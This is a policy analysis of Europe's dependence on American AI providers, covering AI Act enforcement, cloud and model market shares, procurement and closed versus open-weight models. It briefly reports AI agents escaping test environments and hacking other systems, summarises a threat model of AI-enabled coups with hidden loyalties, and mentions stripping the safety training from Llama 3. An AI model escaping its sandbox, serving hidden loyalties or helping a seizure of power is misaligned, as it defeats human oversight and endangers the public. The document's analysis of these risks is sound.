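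On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

The Act may not cover such incidents, because it exempts research and testing that take place before a product goes on sale. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption protects the companies. The Commission could argue that an incident no longer counts as just testing once it reaches somebody else's computers, and that developers must manage serious risks from a model they sell. Its case will probably be stronger if the agents ran on models that Europeans could already buy.

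### Does dependence weaken enforcement?

There is good evidence that the US government has tried to weaken the EU's digital rules. Steptoe's *The EU’s Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, hinted that the US would lower its 50% tariffs on steel and aluminium only if the EU relaxed those rules. An article published by WITA, an American trade association, describes how the Commission responded by taking care not to upset the trade deal or appear to single out American companies in its sovereignty proposals.

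US pressure seems to have affected the timing of the Commission's enforcement, and perhaps the size of some fines, but it has not stopped the Commission from acting. The Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April 2025, in the middle of the tariff dispute. That September it reportedly delayed a fine on Google for several days because Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, was worried about the tariff talks, then fined the company €2.95 billion. In December it fined Elon Musk's X €120 million. The US imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton within weeks, and less than a year later the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic.

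The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI until December 2027. Washington disliked the rules, but European companies, Merz and Macron had also asked for a delay, so the postponement is weaker evidence of American influence than it looks.

These examples mostly concern search, phones and social media. Dependence on AI is different because the AI Act's strongest penalty, taking a model off the European market, would also hurt the European companies that use it. If the Commission did this to Claude, it would do to them roughly what Washington did in June. Hospitals and software firms would complain to Brussels, and an American developer's lawyers would cite those complaints. A fine is much easier to impose. At the annual revenue rate of $14 billion that Anthropic reported in February, a 3% fine would be $420 million, which is large but bearable for a company that investors valued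 at $965 billion.

The Commission could still withdraw one model fairly safely if customers could move to another, which is a good reason to want several suppliers, even if all of them are American. Acting against OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time would be harder, because many customers who left one would want to go to the other. A European company with a tested open-weight fallback would therefore make the Commission's threats slightly more credible, whatever the company thought about the US government.

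Europe's dependence on outside expertise may be a bigger problem than its dependence on outside services. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell point out that the Act's most demanding duties rely on developers' reports about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those reports, for example on computing power and test results. According to the Commission, most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, and the European testing centre it has promised won't exist until 2027. Until then, the Commission will often have to rely on evidence from the companies it is investigating.

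The Commission also depends on developers' goodwill for the Blueprint on access, so its officials may be asking Anthropic to let ENISA and European power companies use its best model while their colleagues decide whether to fine the company. This conflict doesn't have to corrupt an investigation, and banks and their supervisors live with similar ones. But the Commission would be wise to keep the two groups of officials well apart.

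The companies need Europe too. The French inquiry estimates that American technology firms earn roughly a third of their revenue there, and a developer about to sell shares would not want to tell investors that it had left a market of 450 million people. This dependence probably explains why OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice, and it gives the Commission power over both.

The EU has less power over the US government than over US AI providers. The Democrats' victory in the November congressional elections encouraged Brussels to renew its push for global AI rules. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss them, though it would take time, and Virkkunen was raising the subject in the G7, the G20 and the UN. The new Congress might also be more willing to limit the use of export controls against allies, but until it passes such a law, the Commerce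 Department can send another letter like the one in June.

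## December 2026: Who holds the market, and who controls the systems

How badly another such letter would hurt Europe depends on how much of its AI comes from companies that must obey the US government. The figures for cloud services are fairly reliable. Those for chips and models are mostly worldwide or American, so they give only a rough idea of Europe's position.

### Shares of each layer

The European Commission says European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not changed since, while three hyperscalers hold more than 70%. These figures probably come from a market-research firm, because Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) gives the same 29% and 15%, and puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 70%. Smaller American and Asian companies hold the rest.

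These are estimates, and Synergy's Europe includes Britain, which is one of its two largest markets. They cover rented infrastructure, platforms and privately hosted clouds, but not servers that companies run themselves or finished applications such as online office software. They stop in mid-2025, so they can't show whether customers left American providers after the order of June 2026.

European providers' revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. Their 15% share was worth about €9 billion in 2024. Synergy Research Group estimates that US cloud companies invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter.

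*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy's newer worldwide estimates for the third quarter of 2026, when spending on cloud infrastructure was 55% higher than a year earlier. Google had gained three percentage points of market share and Amazon had lost three. Several of the fastest-growing newcomers are also American, including Anthropic, which entered the ranking with 2%.

Such growth does not show that Europeans are ignoring the debate about sovereignty. *US-Infrastruktur boomt* (2026), an article in a German data storage magazine, points out that suppliers rarely publish reliable figures for Europe. The AI boom is concentrated in the US and could easily hide a modest loss of European customers.

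Analysts commonly put Nvidia's share of worldwide sales of data-centre AI chips at 80% to 90% in 2024 and 2025. Nobody seems to publish a separate figure for Europe. Nvidia's share of all AI computing is lower because Google and Amazon also use chips they design themselves, which they offer mainly through their own clouds. A European company that leaves Amazon for a European host therefore often becomes more dependent on Nvidia.

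The best available substitute for European data on models is the Menlo Ventures survey of American companies, which put three developers' combined share of spending at 88%. Menlo owns part of Anthropic, which ranked first in the survey, and Mistral presumably does better in Europe than in the US. But Bitkom found that US providers were extending their lead in Germany, which suggests that the European market is not very different.

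| Layer | Largest suppliers | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia 80% to 90% | Common estimates of worldwide sales, 2024 and 2025 |
| Cloud in Europe | Amazon, Microsoft and Google 70% together; European providers 15% | Europe including Britain, mid-2025, from Synergy Research Group |
| Cloud worldwide | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | Third quarter of 2026, from Haranas |
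| Language models | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | US companies' spending in 2025, from Menlo Ventures |

### What happens to concentration when customers move

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of every company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal companies score 100. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

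Suppose that three cloud companies have 40%, 35% and 25% of a market:

40² + 35² + 25² = 1,600 + 1,225 + 625 = 3,450

Then 15% of demand moves to five new companies of equal size, and the old companies lose customers in proportion to their shares. The old companies now have 34%, 29.75% and 21.25%, and each newcomer has 3%:

34² + 29.75² + 21.25² + 5 × 3² ≈ 2,538

The index falls by about a quarter, although the three old companies still have 85% of the market. If a single newcomer had won the other 15%, the index would have fallen less, to about 2,718. But one company of that size might be a far more useful alternative to Amazon than five small ones, so the lowest index isn't always the best result for a buyer.

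Suppose all eight cloud companies buy 90% of their chips from one supplier and 10% from another. The index for chips is 90² + 10² = 8,200, the same as before the customers moved, so Europe could have a much more competitive cloud market and still be just as dependent on Nvidia.

The index also doesn't measure which government can give a company orders. Calculating it from each country's combined share would help a buyer who fears another June order more. If the three old companies are American and the newcomers European, this version falls from 10,000 before the move to 85² + 15² = 7,450 after it. If the newcomers are also American, it stays at 10,000. Google's gains from Amazon made the worldwide cloud market slightly less concentrated in 2026, but they didn't protect buyers from Commerce Department orders.

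### Where the money goes

The AI Now Institute criticises Europe's AI spending, arguing that much of it ends up strengthening the hyperscalers. Kaltheuner and Saari begin by noting that Anthropic and OpenAI distribute their closed models through the clouds that supply them with capital and computing power, and largely bypass European clouds. When a Spanish bank expands its use of AI with one of the best closed models, an American cloud company usually gets the hosting revenue as well, which helps pay for the next generation of models. Government programmes that encourage companies to adopt AI can have the same effect.

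The way large companies buy software strengthens this tendency. They like to buy through the cloud account they already have, so a European developer that wants to reach them has to sell there, as DeepL now does.

Kaltheuner and Saari also think the EU focuses too much on training models and neglects the next stage, running them for customers. They call this "handover blindness". A start-up might train its model on a public supercomputer and then move it to Microsoft's cloud to serve customers. Training takes weeks or months, but serving customers can continue for years, so Microsoft gets the steadier business.

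Building European machines for inference may not solve the problem if only American companies are large enough to fill them. Kaltheuner and Saari give the example of Apto, an Italian project that relies on large AI companies as its main customers and is the only data centre in the European Investment Fund's infrastructure portfolio. They see the same pattern in "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia supports several of these, including the Dutch company Nebius and Britain's Nscale, with investment, early access to new chips and promises to buy capacity. It has good reason to, because a handful of US companies make up most of its data-centre demand and all of them design rival chips. But many neoclouds have ended up renting their machines to American technology companies.

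| What Europeans pay for | Who receives the money first | What goes to US companies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude through Amazon's cloud | Amazon | Most of it, apart from local costs such as electricity and staff |
| Training on a public supercomputer | The European operator | The cost of Nvidia's chips, and later the hosting fees if the model moves to a hyperscaler |
| An open-weight model in a European cloud | The European cloud company | The cost of the chips |
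| A subsidised data centre with an American tenant | The European builder and owner | The cost of the chips, and any part of the subsidy that lowers the tenant's rent |

The argument is strongest in the first row and weakest in the last, where the American tenant pays rent to a European owner. Europe still loses the use of the machines, which may matter a great deal in a crisis. A public investor could ask for the right to take back some of the capacity in an emergency, which would make an American tenant much less of a problem.

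In Synergy's figures, European providers' share of the market stayed at about 15% after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, which is rough evidence against the wider claim that AI is driving Europeans towards the hyperscalers. Sales of generative AI cloud services were growing by 140% to 160% a year by mid-2025, but these services may still have been too small a part of the market to affect overall shares. Even at constant shares, the 24% growth that Synergy expected in the European market in 2025 would have brought the three hyperscalers about €10 billion more in revenue and all European providers together about €2 billion more.

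AI Now seems right about where most of the additional money goes, but there is little evidence yet that AI has worsened European providers' relative position. Its criticism of CADA is better supported. The proposal aims to triple data-centre capacity but treats cloud computing as one uniform product. Germany's Hetzner rents out GPU servers at very competitive prices but has no ready-made service for running models, so its servers are of little use to a town hall that wants a chatbot.

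### Can public orders give European suppliers enough scale?

Public buyers could help European clouds offer the newest large models by promising to buy for several years, which removes the risk that expensive GPUs will stand idle. This is the best reply to AI Now, and it would cost less than talk of hyperscalers suggests.

At the prices assumed earlier, renting the three servers needed for a model of Kimi K3.1 Pro's size costs about $630,000 a year. A second set as a spare and $300,000 for staff bring the total to less than $1.6 million. A few ministries could guarantee that amount together, and a European host could then offer one of the strongest open-weight models before it had any private customers. It would probably have to charge more than Moonshot does, but the ministries wouldn't want to send their files to Moonshot anyway.

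Building a general rival to Amazon would be harder. John Dinsdale, chief analyst at Synergy Research Group, calls American investment in Europe "an impossible hill to climb" for challengers. He thinks European providers have mostly settled for serving local customers with particular needs, sometimes as partners of the hyperscalers. Public-sector contracts could make that a good business without changing who leads the market.

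There are some signs of new demand. Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026) reports that the Commission awarded its four sovereign-cloud contracts in April, to groups led by Post Telecom in Luxembourg, Proximus in Belgium, STACKIT in Germany and Scaleway in France. The Netherlands has a framework agreement with STACKIT, and the Danish railways now include sovereignty requirements in their purchasing. T-Systems says demand for its sovereign cloud has more than quadrupled since mid-2025, and Nextcloud says demand for its products has grown fivefold since Trump returned to office. Both companies are describing their own sales prospects, and neither growth figure means much without the starting amount.

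The Commission's contracts are worth at most €30 million a year, about 0.3% of what European cloud providers earned in 2024. That is enough to show other buyers that a service works, but not to finance many data centres. By the rough calculation earlier, the 2% of the market that CADA might reserve would have been worth about €1.5 billion in 2025, or 50 times as much. Members of the European Parliament want public bodies to buy more European cloud services, according to Euronews' *Can Europe's tech firms replace the US giants?* (2026). Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, made a similar case to EU leaders at their first AI summit, in Dublin in November. *Microsoft outage revives Europe's sovereignty push* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that only 20% of European digital services run on European infrastructure.

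Mistral's choices complicate the case a little. Kaltheuner and Saari note that the company was Scaleway's best-known customer but is now building its own computing centres with Nvidia's support. That keeps the business in Europe, but Scaleway loses a large, steady customer that would have helped it grow. Public orders would have a similar weakness if every ministry demanded a slightly different system, because suppliers could reuse little of their work.

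Public orders also can't put a closed model into a European cloud without its developer's consent, so a guarantee to Scaleway is of little use if officials insist on Claude. Suppliers eventually have to win private customers as well. The EU's Data Act makes it easier to switch cloud providers. The Commission hopes this will help European providers, but it also makes it easier for customers to leave a European provider that disappoints them.

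### The case for a few closed models

More suppliers would give European buyers more choice. It is much less clear that they would make AI safer, because the powers buyers want to take from closed developers are largely the ones those developers use to prevent harm.

A developer that looks for criminals among its users needs the power to read what they type. Withdrawing a dangerous model means stopping the service, and correcting a fault means changing the model without asking every customer. Anyone who wants AI strictly supervised but doesn't want developers to have these powers has to decide which matters more in a given case.

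In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks depend heavily on how developers train, test and protect their models, and on whether they are willing or required to hold one back "when something looks wrong". Amodei heads Anthropic, which sells closed models, but experience gives his argument some support. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. It closed the accounts and warned the organisations affected. A few of the attacks had already succeeded, so the monitoring was far from perfect, but Anthropic could not have detected any of them if the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own server.

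A few large developers are also easier to regulate than many people running their own models. The European Commission can write to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that escaped from tests, but it would struggle to contact everyone who runs a model on their own GPU. When Anthropic added its new classifier to Fable 5, the change reached every user at once. If users had run their own copies, each would have had to install it.

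These companies, or a government that controls them, could abuse such power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes how a small group might use AI to seize control of a country. Leaders have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems loyal to one person could replace many of them. Somebody could also build a hidden loyalty into systems that others use, or keep the strongest systems for a small group.

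No one has carried out such a coup, so the paper relies on plausible mechanisms and historical comparisons. But exclusive access could be a problem for Europe even without a coup. In late June 2026, selected American organisations had Mythos, which finds flaws in software, while ENISA was still waiting for access. If one country could find weaknesses in everyone's systems a year before its allies could, the allies would have good reason to worry about its intentions, however friendly its government was.

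### The case for many copies

Self-hosting spreads this power. A Dutch hospital, an Indian bank and a Brazilian university can each run the same open-weight model, and no developer can switch off all their copies. But a company with 100,000 GPUs can run many more agents on it than the hospital can, so open weights do little to spread the power that comes from computing capacity.

The drawback is that nobody can recall the weights once they are released. If researchers discover a month later that a model gives good advice on making a pathogen, the developer can delete only its own copy. The safeguards are also easy to remove. In 2024 Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, removed the safety training from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 in half an hour on a single GPU.

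Developers can test for this before release. In August 2025, OpenAI researchers trained the company's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, and in biology it added only slightly to what other open-weight models could do. Comparing gpt-oss with existing models was a reasonable way to decide whether to release it, but the method is less reassuring as a general rule because each release raises the baseline for the next. Many small increases could eventually make a very dangerous model available, even if no single release added much danger.

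Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts related to biological threats from the training data of models with about seven billion weights. The models resisted relearning the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, and their other abilities did not suffer. They could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt. The method would also be hard to apply to hacking, since repairing software takes much the same knowledge as attacking it.

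These risks come mainly from publishing a model, not from a Munich company's decision to run it. Once Moonshot has released Kimi, an insurer that installs a copy gives criminals nothing they couldn't download themselves. The insurer is responsible for its own safeguards, such as filters, access rights and logs. A firm with one overworked engineer may neglect them, but that mostly endangers the firm and its customers.

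Governments have a harder decision when they pay for new models. If the EU funded an open-weight model that matched the best available, neither Washington nor the EU could later withdraw it. That trade-off is good for translation or summaries, but might be terrible for a model as good at hacking as Mythos. As a compromise, a European developer could keep the weights private and install copies for selected hospitals, banks and ministries under contract, as Mistral already does with some models. Several operators could then keep the service running, though each would have to protect its copy from theft.

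### Failures that many users share

On 13 November 2026, while EU leaders were discussing AI in Dublin, Microsoft's Outlook and Teams stopped working for millions of people in 74 countries, including many officials at the summit. The outage lasted nearly 24 hours, according to Stan, and no government had ordered it. Johannes Schätzl, a German member of parliament, argued that the measure of sovereignty should be whether an organisation can keep working during such an outage.

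Large providers are often more reliable than their customers would be on their own, but customers who share a provider can lose service at the same time. Suppose a hospital's own server is down 1% of the time and a shared cloud 0.1%. The hospital would lose about 88 hours a year with its own server and about nine with the cloud, so the cloud is better for that hospital. But if ten neighbouring hospitals use the same cloud, they all lose the same nine hours, and none of them can take over another's work. If they had separate servers that failed independently, all ten would almost never be down at once.

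Models run by different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four possible answers, two independent wrong guesses would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

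A fallback model therefore protects a company much better from outages than from errors. If a bank uses Claude to check Kimi's assessment of a loan, agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it seems. Spreading copies of one open-weight model across Europe helps even less, since every copy has the same blind spots and would respond to the same hidden trigger. Electricity companies and hospitals would benefit from keeping some staff who can do the work without any model.

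### When developers hold back their best models

European buyers can also lose access to newer models without a government order or an outage. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

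According to Amodei's essay, Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, until January, so that it could better protect the weights and improve the model's behaviour. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company might extend the delay and was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

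Other developers may face the same decision. A week earlier, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) had reported concerns among staff at both companies, based on more than two dozen sources.

Unlike the order in June, the pause lets existing customers keep the models they already use. A hospital that uses Claude to summarise records keeps the model it has tested, and may benefit from not having to test a new one. A software company that promised customers a feature based on the next Claude has a real problem. A power company that wants the best model to look for flaws in its systems might have one too, though its attackers can't buy the next Claude either.

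Buyers can switch to a competitor if only one developer withholds new models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If all the American developers stopped releasing new models, Chinese open-weight models could therefore become the best available within a year, provided that Beijing still allowed their publication. Self-hosting would then be much more attractive to Europeans, and the safety benefit of the American pause would be running out.

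Raschka's 93-day gap would shrink in that case, while the gap between open-weight models and the models developers use privately could be growing. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a company could use unreleased models to speed up its own research and gain enormous power before outsiders noticed. As a trial, Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop the next. Nolan reports that Amodei would like a general waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The EU's AI Act mainly covers models that developers put on the European market, so the Commission would have a weaker claim to inspect a model that a San Francisco developer uses only internally.

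A developer may also give a few chosen customers early access to a held-back model, as happened with Mythos. The Commission's planned Blueprint for access would then matter much more than it seemed to in July, because being on the developer's list could for months be the only way to use the best models. European companies left off the list while their American competitors were on it would have a legitimate complaint, even if the developer had chosen its customers purely on safety grounds.

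Amodei wants the US government to have a part in such decisions. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for blocking the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Published tests would be much better for European buyers than a letter late on a Friday evening, because they could see a refusal coming and plan for it. But American officials would still decide which American models Europeans could use, unless the US government agreed to share the testing with its allies.
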